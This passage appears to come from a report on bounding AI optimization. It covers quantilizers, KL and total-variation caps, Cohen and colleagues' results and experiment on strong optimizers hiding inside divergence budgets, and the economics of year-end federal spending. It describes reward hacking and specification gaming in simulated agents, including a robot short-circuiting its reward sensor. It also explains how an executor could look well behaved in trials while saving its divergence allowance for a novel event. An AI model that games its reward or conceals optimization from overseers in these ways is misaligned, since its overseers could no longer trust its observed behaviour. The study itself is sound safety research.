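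These agents knew about the limit and had a reason not to finish without an answer, and they seem to have treated the limit as the time to answer. Liu and colleagues' search agent, by contrast, left most of a large budget unused, but it had no running count of what it had used.

Being allowed to answer without evidence made one model, Qwen3-8B, stop too early. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before getting any real result. No model did as well on its own as an agent with a stopping rule enforced from outside. Several of the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may judge better when to stop.

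A bounded reward can also fail during training. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for finishing, they earned some for relieving three "needs" that grew over time, for example by picking up the key. If $D_t$ measures the total need at step $t$, the reward for relief at that step is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these rewards add up to

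$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 0.75,$$

so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 from relief, whatever it does.

Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs at once. The best plan is to use it once or twice and then finish the task, which earns at least 1.46 after discounting later rewards. Yet only 2 of 80 agents with the reset action learned to finish, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents with the reset action earned about 0.7 and acted almost at random, so Metoyer thinks it is more accurate to say they failed to learn the task than that they learned to cheat.

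Metoyer then penalized the agents for each reset. With a penalty of 0.01, 3 of 20 agents learned the task, compared with 1 of 20 with no penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 learned it, although 7 of them still used the reset at least once per episode on average.

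## Quantilizers and limits on distance from trusted behaviour

Most of the allowances so far count what an executor does. A manager can instead limit how far the executor's choices differ from those of people the manager trusts. For example, the manager might use records of past migrations to estimate how often experienced engineers choose each possible plan, and use those frequencies as a *base distribution*. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans by its own score, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in a 2016 paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Quantilizing is a more exact version of satisficing, in which the base distribution determines how likely the agent is to take each of the good plans.

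Suppose engineers choose among four plans, and the executor's score is the number of minutes saved:

| Plan | Minutes saved | Chosen by engineers | Chosen by a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the messy records | 300 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Rewrite the loading program | 200 | 3.9% | 39% |
| Convert two tables to a faster format | 100 | 10% | 60% |
| Make only the usual repairs | 0 | 86% | 0% |

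The quantilizer fills its top 10% starting with the highest-scoring plan. Deleting records and rewriting the program make up 4% of what engineers do, so table conversion supplies the other 6%. Multiplying these shares by ten gives the last column. A maximizer would delete the records on every job, while the quantilizer does so on one job in a hundred.

### A ceiling on every plan

Let $\gamma(a)$ be the chance that an engineer chooses plan $a$, and $Q(a)$ the chance that the quantilizer does. If the plan lies wholly inside the top fraction, $Q(a) = \gamma(a)/q$. A plan on the boundary gets less than that, and a plan below it gets nothing. So for every plan

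$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

If plan $a$ does harm $h(a)$, and harm is never negative, then multiplying both sides by $h(a)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,h(a).$$

With $q = 0.1$, a quantilizer chooses a harmful plan at most once in 100 jobs if engineers choose it once in 1,000, and expected harm rises at most tenfold. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's results, gives the same tenfold limit, and a limit of 100 times for $q = 0.01$. These limits hold even if the manager doesn't know which plans are harmful or has never thought of them.

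An agent that maximizes expected score, with the single rule that no plan may have more than $1/q$ times its base probability, makes exactly the quantilizer's choices. Moving probability from a worse plan to a better one always raises the expected score, so the agent raises the best plan to its ceiling, then the next best, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. In the table, deletion and rewriting are both at ten times their base probability, while conversion is only at six times because the total reached 1 before conversion reached its ceiling.

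So although Taylor meant the quantilizer to optimize less, it uses all the deviation its ceiling allows, much as a maximizer does under a binding cap, unless engineers already choose the best plan more often than $q$. If 20% of them chose that plan, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would choose it every time, which is only five times as often as the engineers do, when the ceiling allows ten.

Using the whole allowance is tolerable because each plan has its own ceiling. An executor allowed 20 changes can make none on harmless steps and all 20 on one customer's records, but a quantilizer that stays below one plan's ceiling can't exceed another's in return. The manager also can't raise the ceiling on any single plan without losing the guarantee, since all the harm might lie in that plan.

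The same rule partly answers the worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer or build one. MIRI points out that delegating to a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If engineers hand a job to an unrestrained optimizer once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer does so at most once in 100.

A firm could get a similar guarantee by sampling ten plans from the base distribution and using the one with the highest score. A plan can be chosen only if it is among the ten, so its chance of being chosen is at most ten times its base probability. In the example this saves 112 minutes on average, compared with the quantilizer's 141, because it doesn't raise the probabilities of all the best plans to that limit. The method needs many samples when $q$ is very small, about a million for a $q$ of one in a million.

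### What the guarantee assumes

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides a plan's true value into the score $U$ that the agent sees and a hidden part $I$ that the designer left out. Carey assumes that the people who provided the demonstrations lose no more than $k$ on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive, Taylor's guarantee is

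$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U + I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Suppose the engineers' own migrations cause an average of 6 minutes of hidden harm. The guarantee then depends on $q$ as follows:

| $q$ | Average minutes saved | Worst possible hidden harm | Guaranteed net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the engineers) | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.14 | 129 | 43 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 141 | 60 | 81 |
| 0.04 | 203 | 150 | 53 |
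| 0.001 (always delete) | 300 | 6,000 | −5,700 |

In the worst case, all the hidden harm comes from deleting records. Since engineers delete them only once in 1,000 jobs, an average loss of 6 minutes per job could come from a loss of 6,000 minutes each time they do. The best guarantee is at $q = 0.14$, where the quantilizer chooses among the three faster plans in the same proportions as engineers do and drops only the slow one.

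Allowing for hidden benefits weakens the guarantee quickly. If the hidden part can be as high as $c$, Carey's version subtracts another $c(1-q)/q$. With $q = 0.1$ and possible benefits of just 10 minutes, the guaranteed saving falls from 81 minutes to −9, which is worse than copying the engineers. This happens because the engineers' benefits and harms can cancel out in the average. Their usual repairs might include a conversation with a colleague that prevents trouble later, and that benefit could hide larger harms. A quantilizer that drops the usual repairs loses the benefit and may multiply the harms. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

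When the hidden part has no upper limit, quantilization no longer gives the best guarantee. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, the best guarantee comes from either optimizing fully or copying the demonstrations. If neither has a limit, only copying gives any guarantee. Carey also considers agents that maximize a weighted sum of the score and similarity to the demonstrations. These agents tend to choose the same plan every time, so their possible losses are unbounded when there are very many plans to choose from.

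Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the agent's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. An ordinary reinforcement learner exploited the score in all three. In the first task, a car started between two hills and had to reach a finish line, but the score was how far right it was, so the learner parked it on the right-hand hill. In the second, a hopping robot was meant to move forward and stay upright but was scored for leaning forward, and the learner made it lean until it fell over. The third was a pinball game with its usual score, in which the learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which the designer didn't want.

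The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring human attempts, did better than the optimizer on every task. Compared with an agent that imitated all the attempts, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did clearly better on the hopping robot, while larger values of $q$ made little difference. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than this agent on the other two tasks. One of these, pinball, was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, so the theory predicted the results poorly. Carey notes that the quantilizers could only approximate the distribution they were meant to follow, because they had only samples of human play. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games, for example, gives a quantilizer only about four games to learn from.

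Random choice can also protect an agent from errors in its reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. A maximizer may therefore go straight to the shower. The paper shows that quantilization may help if states with high reward greatly outnumber those with faulty readings. If 1,000 states look excellent and five of them are faulty, a robot that picks among them at random ends up in a faulty one 0.5% of the time.

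*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's thinking, rejects both satisficers and quantilizers as unlikely to be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere and so greatly reduce its performance. In the migration example, a manager who knew that deletion was the only dangerous plan could forbid it and save 200 minutes on every job. The quantilizer saves 141 and still deletes records occasionally, so it has an advantage only against dangers that the manager can't list in advance.

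### Many small steps

An executor that quantilizes each step separately can move much further from the base distribution than $q$ suggests. Every step can make its action up to $1/q$ times as likely, so over $T$ steps the chance of a whole sequence satisfies

$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_T) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_T).$$

With $q = 0.1$ and four steps, the factor is 10,000, enough to raise a sequence's probability from one in a million to one in 100. With six steps, the bound for that sequence reaches 1 and no longer limits its probability.

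Suppose a migration involves 20 tables, each with an old backup. Engineers delete each backup half the time, independently, and each deletion saves a minute. The firm can cope unless all 20 are deleted, which happens in about one job in a million. An executor that quantilizes each choice with $q = 0.5$ deletes every backup, because deletion is always in the better-scoring half. The firm then loses all 20 backups on every job, even though no single choice is more than twice as likely as before.

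If the executor instead quantilizes over complete plans with $q = 0.5$, it loses all the backups in about two of every million jobs. It also saves less time, deleting about 12 backups on average instead of 20. Dividing the same overall factor of 2 evenly among the steps would limit each choice to 1.035 times its base probability.

A ceiling on each step is enough if the total harm is the sum of harms from unrelated steps, because the expected harm at each step at most doubles, and so does the total. But the manager has to know that no combination of ordinary choices is dangerous, and the backups example shows that such a combination can easily be dangerous.

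Real plans also respond to events along the way. One limit on the whole plan can handle this if the job is a finite *Markov decision process*, which has a fixed list of possible states and known chances of moving between them after each action. Let $Z_\sigma(s)$ be the share of time that engineers spend in state $s$, and $Z_\pi(s)$ the executor's share. (Both can give later time less weight.) If the engineers' hidden harm averages at most $\eta$, the executor's can average at most $\eta$ times its largest ratio to the engineers' behavior. To get the best guaranteed result, it therefore maximizes

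$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)\,R(s) \;-\; \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$. This version puts a price on departure, so the executor stops when raising the largest ratio would gain it less than $\eta$ per unit. It can no longer simply take the top fraction of states, because it can reach a state only through the actions available to it.

The best policy depends only on the current state and the time, and standard algorithms can find it about as easily as they solve ordinary planning problems. But this approach assumes that hidden harm adds up state by state. The backup problem fits this assumption only if the state includes how many backups are gone. If the state also includes records for every table, customer and colleague, there are soon far too many states to list.

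### Other measures of distance

Besides the ratio $Q(a)/\gamma(a)$, another measure of how far an executor departs from the engineers is *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that the executor moves from some plans to others. When this distance is limited, the executor takes probability from the plans with the lowest scores and gives all of it to the best one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, only optimal actions gain probability, and point out that this happens even if the base distribution matches the trusted people perfectly. In the migration, a limit of 0.1 lets the executor delete records in 10.1% of jobs, 101 times as often as the engineers.

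The *KL divergence* from the base distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\gamma) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the executor's chance of choosing plan $a$. If the executor pays a price of $\tau$ for each nat of divergence, its best policy reweights the base distribution exponentially:

$$P^*(a) \;\propto\; \gamma(a)\,e^{U(a)/\tau}.$$

A high KL penalty keeps the executor close to what the engineers do, and a lower one moves it toward the plans with the highest scores. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that, even in tasks with many steps, any other policy falls short of the best one by exactly $\tau$ times its expected divergence from the best one. The best policy is therefore unique. If every plan has the same score, the best policy is to do what the engineers do, so the penalty gives an indifferent executor a reason to leave the rest of its allowance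 unused.

If the plans differ in score, an executor under a KL cap behaves as if each nat of divergence carried a penalty, set at the level that brings it exactly to the cap. It uses less than the cap only if the cap is loose enough to let it choose the best plan every time. Deletion has a base probability of one in 1,000, so a cap of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats is enough for the executor to delete records on every job.

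The quantilizer in the example has a KL divergence of almost exactly 2 nats, so a cap of 2 nats makes a fair comparison:

| Limit | Delete | Rewrite | Convert | Usual repairs | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, copying the engineers | 0.1% | 3.9% | 10% | 86% | 18 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 1% | 39% | 60% | 0% | 141 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 10.1% | 3.9% | 10% | 76% | 48 |
| KL, 2 nats | 13.6% | 56.7% | 15.5% | 14.2% | 170 |

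The executor saves the most time under the KL cap, but it deletes records far more often than under the quantilizer. The cap limits an average over plans, so the executor can depart far from the engineers' behaviour on deletion by staying closer to it elsewhere. The gap between the two methods grows with the allowance. Under a cap of 10 nats, an event with a base probability of one in a million can become about 76% likely. A quantilizer with the equivalent $q$ of $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000, can raise it to 2.2% at most. A KL cap still has one advantage over a limit on total variation, because it gives zero probability to any plan that engineers would never choose.

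### When the base distribution is an imitation

In practice the manager doesn't know exactly how likely engineers are to choose each plan, so the base distribution comes from a model trained to predict their choices. Developers also use a predictive model as the base when they fine-tune a language model and limit how far it diverges from an earlier version. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a limit can fail even when the base model's imitation is excellent.

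Part of the problem is that divergences don't combine the way ordinary distances do. Suppose engineers never delete messy records, but the imitator gives deletion a 1 in 1,000 chance because its training data included too few jobs to rule deletion out. The engineers' divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. An executor that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the engineers is infinite, because it sometimes deletes messy records, which they never do.

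Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. It considers every possible computer program that might describe how the trusted people behave, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates those weights as it watches. Now suppose something happens for the first time, an event $E$ that no earlier moment fits. For an agent with utility function $U$ and any value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy that achieves more than $v$ and whose divergence from the imitator is at most

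$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi\big) + d \quad\text{bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to events so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The third term gives the program the number it needs to know when it has found a good enough policy. (One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

The proof takes any program that predicts the engineers well and adds a short clause saying that once an event $E$ has happened, such as the firm's first migration on a leap day, they will pursue $U$ as effectively as possible. The clause adds some number $\Delta$ of bits, so the new program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Both programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier record of the engineers' work can favor one over the other. Once $E$ happens, the imitator has to give at least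 $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to the engineers suddenly optimizing $U$. An agent that acts on that possibility diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits, however carefully the real engineers would have behaved.

A quantilizer has the same problem, because its ceiling also depends on the probabilities the imitator assigns. With a $q$ of $2^{-\Delta}$ or less, it could follow the optimizing policy every time.

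Collecting more records helps little. The number of records doesn't appear in the theorem's bound. More records do rule out switches triggered by events that have already happened, so the next new event has to be more complicated. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so doubling the firm's archive would hardly let a manager loosen the limit.

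The executor can also wait for the event without using up its allowance. Divergence before and after the event counts toward the same total, so an executor with no urgent work can imitate the engineers closely and save nearly all of its allowance for the first leap day. If a manager measures very little divergence over a long trial, the executor may be well behaved, or it may be saving most of its allowance for later.

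How bad this is depends on whether a near-optimal policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider a reward that an agent could maximize by taking control of the reward signal. If the reward captured what people wanted, the same theorem would be reassuring.

### Budgets of 10 and 20 nats

They looked for a milder version of this problem in the simulated-teacher experiment mentioned earlier. Mixtral, an open language model from the French company Mistral, served as the base policy and also played the student. The agent earned a reward after each student reply, and each conversation lasted 256 tokens, so shorter exchanges allowed more rewards.

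A fixed penalty per token, the usual method for language models, proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so prevented the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built the cap into the agent's network. At each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to use and could not choose a distribution that exceeded the target. The researchers raised the total allowance gradually from zero during the first half of training.

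With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early on to establish that the teacher says nothing. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. Like establishing the silence, this switch used up budget only once. With 10 nats, the agent also moved toward silence, but its budget was too small to change the spacing or ensure that replies stayed empty.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations:

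| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the original model | original, 84.7% | original, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against the original model | original, 88.7% | original, 96.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between two and five percentage points. Doubling the allowance made the teaching worse, although the agent with 20 nats could have stopped at 10.

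A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behavior that the original model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would keep answering a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats away from the people Mixtral had learned to imitate.

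They also doubled the conversation's length without changing the total budget, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with a budget of 20. Since continued silence adds so little divergence, they advise developers to track total divergence rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies having short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably earns the most reward, but it isn't simple *because* it earns the most reward. No unprecedented event set off the change, and nothing catastrophic followed. Three agents had the larger budget and four had the smaller, and the researchers discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to earn much reward. That was reasonable for a study of strong optimization, but it makes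 the results a poor estimate of how often training produces strong optimizers. The theorem also describes an imitator that no computer can run, and real language models may generalize from familiar cases quite differently.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every theory of how the engineers behave that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories assigns it. Suppose three theories put the chance that the engineers delete records at 0, 0.2% and 1%, and the chance that they make the usual repairs at 90%, 85% and 80%. The imitator then gives deleting records a probability of 0 and the usual repairs a probability of 80%. When the theories disagree, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and it asks for help the rest of the time.

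With high probability, the true description of the engineers is among the plausible theories. When it is, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineers would. Any executor within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the engineers. By the same argument, a quantilizer's ceiling relative to the imitator would also hold relative to the engineers. The researchers describe this as changing the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

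An executor of this kind would ask the manager for help in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it had used up its allowance. The probability of asking falls toward zero with experience, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. But nobody knows how to run the method efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible theories, though they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same thing. Staying close to human behaviour also limits how much better than humans the agent can get.

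Cohen and colleagues published the work at a conference in 2025, and Michael Cohen has since explored a design that doesn't limit distance from human behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but starts out believing that a reward of $-L$, a very large loss, is possible. Once it has received good rewards for a long time, it has little to gain from trying anything new. Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and a novel shortcut seems 99% likely to bring a reward of 1 and 1% likely to bring the loss. The shortcut's expected value is about −9, so the agent keeps to what it knows. If the best value the agent can foresee drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also act at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

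Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time, and that its optimizing part never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. Like the Solomonoff imitator, the agent is an ideal that no computer can run exactly, and both results depend on the quality of the mentors. The second result also covers only the first occurrence of each kind of event. If an engineer acting as mentor deletes messy records once, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from deleting them on every later job, whereas a quantilizer would still have a limit on how often it deleted them.

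## Why organizations spend their whole budgets

Government agencies worked under spending limits long before AI agents did, and they keep detailed records of what they bought and when. Most US federal agencies must commit each year's discretionary money by September 30 or return it to the Treasury, and many rush to buy things in the last few days. This resembles an executor using up its allowance, but an agency can have several reasons for spending everything, and only some of them would also apply to an AI agent.

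### The last week of September

*Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) gives the most thorough account of the year-end rush to spend. It uses records of 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the fiscal year accounted for 8.7% of the year's spending, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

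In the 2013 working paper, Liebman and Mahoney report that spending surged at every major agency in the last week of the year. That week's share of annual contract spending ranged from 3.6% at the Department of Transportation to 20.4% at the State Department. The surge was largest for purchases that agencies can make at almost any time. They committed 28.6% of their construction money and 18.4% of their furniture money in the last week, but only 0.7% of their fuel money, because they cannot legally buy next year's fuel with this year's budget.

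A former procurement officer on the West Coast told the economists Liebman and Mahoney about a phone call that came at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East. The caller asked whether the officer could use some money in the three hours left. Small contracts in the Pacific time zone did jump on the final day. But in the published version of their paper, after Liebman and Mahoney controlled for agency, year and type of purchase, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

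The surge has barely changed since then. Open the Books, a group that campaigns against government waste, reports in *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners* that the Pentagon has spent an average of $62.4 billion on grants and contracts each September since 2008, compared with $28.9 billion in other months. September therefore accounts for about 16% of the year's spending, the same share Liebman and Mahoney found for the Pentagon's contracts. In September 2025 the Pentagon spent a record $93.4 billion, including $50.1 billion in the last five working days. Its contracts alone came to $521 billion that fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026), so September's share was still less than 18%, and the record seems to be due more to a bigger budget than to a bigger year-end rush.

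Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports that 37% of nondefense agencies' contract spending for the year came in the last quarter ($103.6 billion of $277.2 billion), although canceled contracts and policy changes had made spending in the previous quarter unusually low.

### Lower ratings for late projects

A purchase made late in the fiscal year isn't necessarily a bad one, so Liebman and Mahoney also looked at quality. They used a government website that rated 686 large IT projects, worth $130 billion in total, from 0 to 10. The rating combined cost, punctuality and a judgment by the agency's chief information officer.

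| Share rated below 4 | Started in the last week | Started earlier in the year |
|---|---|---|
| By money | 48.7% | 8.6% |
| By number of projects | 10.6% | 5.7% |

The gap is much larger when measured by money than by number of projects, because a few very expensive late projects received low ratings. *Use it or lose it* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, gives 25.79% and 3.04% as the shares of projects with the lowest ratings, but those are shares of money. The working paper's figures by number of projects are 8.5% and 2.9%.

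In the working paper, the odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high for last-week projects as for other projects when the economists weighted projects by spending. The estimate varied with which other differences they controlled for. The odds were about 1.8 times as high when they counted every project equally.

Nearly all of the difference came from the chief information officers' judgments. Year-end projects scored about the same as others on cost and punctuality, but those scores are less informative because agencies could reset a project's targets after missing them. Officers might have rated a project lower just because they remembered the September rush. To check this, Liebman and Mahoney compared officers who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, and found lower ratings for year-end projects in both groups.

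The late projects could be worse because agencies leave their least valuable ideas until last, or because overworked staff manage them badly. Contracts open to competition were slightly more likely to attract only one bid in the last week of the fiscal year, which is some sign of haste. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

### A department that could keep its savings

Since 1992, the Department of Justice has had special permission to carry over unused money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, and spend it on IT and similar projects during the next five years. Its other spending has no such arrangement, which allows a comparison both within the department and with the rest of the government:

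| Share of spending in the last week | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, IT money was more likely than other money to be spent in the last week, but at Justice it was much less likely. Taking both differences into account, carry-over is associated with a drop of 9.5 percentage points in the share spent in the last week.

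The evidence on quality is far weaker. Only one of the department's 15 rated projects began in the last week. It had the highest rating, but one project is weak evidence about late projects in general, and Liebman and Mahoney also urge caution.

### What carry-over might be worth

To estimate the gain from carry-over, the economists built a model of an agency that does not know how much it will need money later in the year. In the simplest version, the agency has a budget $B$ for two half-years. Spending $x$ in half-year $m$ is worth $\alpha_m v(x)$, where $\alpha_m$ measures how great the need is and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The agency sees $\alpha_1$ before it chooses $x_1$, and maximizes

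$$\alpha_1 v(x_1) + \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_2 v(x_2)\big] \quad\text{subject to } x_1 + x_2 \le B.$$

Suppose the budget is $100 million, $v(x)$ is $\ln x$, and $\alpha$ is equally likely to be 0.5 (a quiet half-year) or 1.5 (a busy one). The agency then spends $33 million in a quiet first half and $60 million in a busy one, which averages about $47 million. It spends the rest in the second half, whether that half is quiet or busy. If both halves are quiet, the last dollar of the year does half as much good as the last dollar of the first half. The agency was right to keep a reserve, but it spent the reserve wastefully because no need arose and the money was about to expire.

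Liebman and Mahoney then fitted a monthly version of the model to the actual September surge and the drop in ratings. In that version, Congress could allow full carry-over, cut the agency's budget by 13%, and still get the same value from its spending. The main figures changed little between the working paper and publication:

| | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Last week compared with the rest of the year | 4.9 times | 4.9 times |
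| Odds of a lower rating for late projects | 2.2 to 5.6 times | at least 2.3 times |
| Gain from full carry-over | 13% | 13% |
| Part of that gain from two-year budgets | 70% | 64% |
| Part of that gain from a four-month grace period | 90% | 90% |

The published estimate of the gain rises from 13% to 16% with a different formula for the value of spending. *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that a three-month grace period achieves 90% of the gain, but the figure in the working paper is almost three-quarters.

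The model assumes that Congress and the agency agree about what is worth buying, except that the agency ignores what the money would be worth elsewhere. A manager can't assume such agreement with an executor whose score leaves out harm, so the 13% is not an estimate of the gain from carry-over in a migration.

### Why agencies spend everything

An agency gets nothing for leaving expiring money unspent, so expiry is enough to explain full spending whenever there is still something useful to buy. The Justice Department comparison is the best evidence of this. Losing a small part of the money may also be enough. Late in fiscal 2026, the Pentagon had tens of billions of dollars that it could legally have kept for later years, but any uncommitted part faced an 8.3% cut on October 1. Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) estimates that the Pentagon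 committed about $60 billion of this money in roughly two months. With a cut of that size, spending a dollar on something worth 95 cents is better than saving it and keeping about 92 cents.

The threatened cut may not have been the only reason, because senators had complained in July that more than $75 billion remained unspent. The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, did hold some money back. Newsroom America's *Department of War Obligates 97.5% of $152.4 Billion OBBBA Funding* (2026) reports the department's statement that it reserved part of the funding for three offices to keep investment options open in 2027.

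The **ratchet effect** is the incentive to spend in full because underspending leads to a smaller allowance next time. Martin Weitzman's 1980 paper on the ratchet principle analyzed the same problem for production targets, where a factory that beats its target gets a harder one the following year. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of $b$ for each unit above target, and each extra unit raises the next target by $\lambda$ units. If the manager discounts the future at a rate $r$ per year, the bonus has the same effect as a one-off bonus of

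$$\frac{b}{1 + \lambda/r}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 0.1$, five-sixths of the incentive disappears, so the factory limits its output. An agency with a budget instead spends more to protect its future funding.

The ratchet can make an executor use more of its allowance than expiry would. In the smaller migration from earlier, $x$ changes save $30x - x^2$ minutes, and the executor stops at 15 of its 20 allowed changes. Suppose the next job is the larger one, where $x$ changes save $60x - x^2$ minutes, and the manager sets its cap at the number of changes the executor has just used. Five more changes on the first job lose 25 minutes, but they raise the next cap from 15 to 20, which saves an extra 125. The executor therefore makes all 20 changes on the first job, even though the last five are harmful there by its own measure.

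Agency staff often cite fear of future cuts, but statistical evidence for the ratchet is thin. Liebman and Mahoney mention it only in passing, and their model produces the September surge without it. The ratchet also seems to have been weak at the Justice Department, which carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006. Saving that money would have been pointless if Congress had cut the next budget by the same amount.

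In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), William Niskanen argues that **managers value a large budget for its own sake**, because pay, reputation and power tend to grow with it. Some officials do treat spending as an achievement. In the 2026 statement, the Pentagon's chief financial officer praised its "record-high execution rate", meaning the share of its money that it had committed. The link with pay is less clear. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that growth in a US federal agency did little to raise its employees' salaries, and Niskanen later shifted his emphasis from the total budget to the part that managers can use as they like. A taste for spending also explains the timing poorly, since a manager who simply enjoyed spending would have no reason to wait until the last week of September.

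**Parkinson's law** holds that work expands to fill the time available. It comes from a humorous essay that C. Northcote Parkinson published in *The Economist* in 1955. His best-known figures are for the British navy between 1914 and 1928, when the number of large warships in service fell by two-thirds and the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%. The office grew while its apparent workload shrank, but the figures don't show why. A 1966 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Eugene Gerard gives more direct evidence. People who had been given too much time for a task took longer over a similar one afterward, even though they could then work at their own pace. The law predicts slow, padded work throughout the year, so it doesn't explain a surge in spending in the last week.

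### Good reasons for spending late

Some late spending comes from decisions outside the agency. Congress never finished its annual spending bills on time between 2000 and 2009, and an agency can't plan purchases well before it knows its budget. A ten-week delay, which was about average, was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the last quarter's share of the year's spending. Money can also be delayed after Congress approves it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Funds Lurch at Erratic Pace Through Trump's Roadblocks* (2025) reports that the White House was holding up billions of dollars with a week left in fiscal 2025. A year later, the Pentagon committed the last $93 million of a $400 million fund for Ukrainian weapons in about a week, after lawmakers had complained for months that the money was moving too slowly.

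Agencies can also prepare large contracts, which take weeks or months of work, in case money is left over at the end of the year. By number, almost two-thirds of the IT projects from the last week of the year were rated 6 or higher, not much below the 70% for the rest of the year. A ban on late purchases would block many good ones.

Not every agency rushes to spend at the end of the year. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *Curbing Wasteful Year-End Federal Government Spending*, Fichtner reports that the Department of Energy spent only 5.7% of its contract money in the last month of fiscal 2015, compared with 8.3% if spending had been even across the year. The department relies on contractors to run large laboratories, so it probably has few purchases that can wait until September.

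Year-end surges also occur outside the US. A 2009 International Monetary Fund report called them a common phenomenon, and Fichtner lists Canada, Taiwan and the United Kingdom as examples. Canada lets agencies carry over up to 5% of their budgets, yet in 2012 the minister in charge of its Treasury Board was still calling for an end to "March madness", the rush to spend before the fiscal year closes. A small carry-over evidently doesn't always end the surges, or at least doesn't end complaints about them.

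### Objections to carry-over

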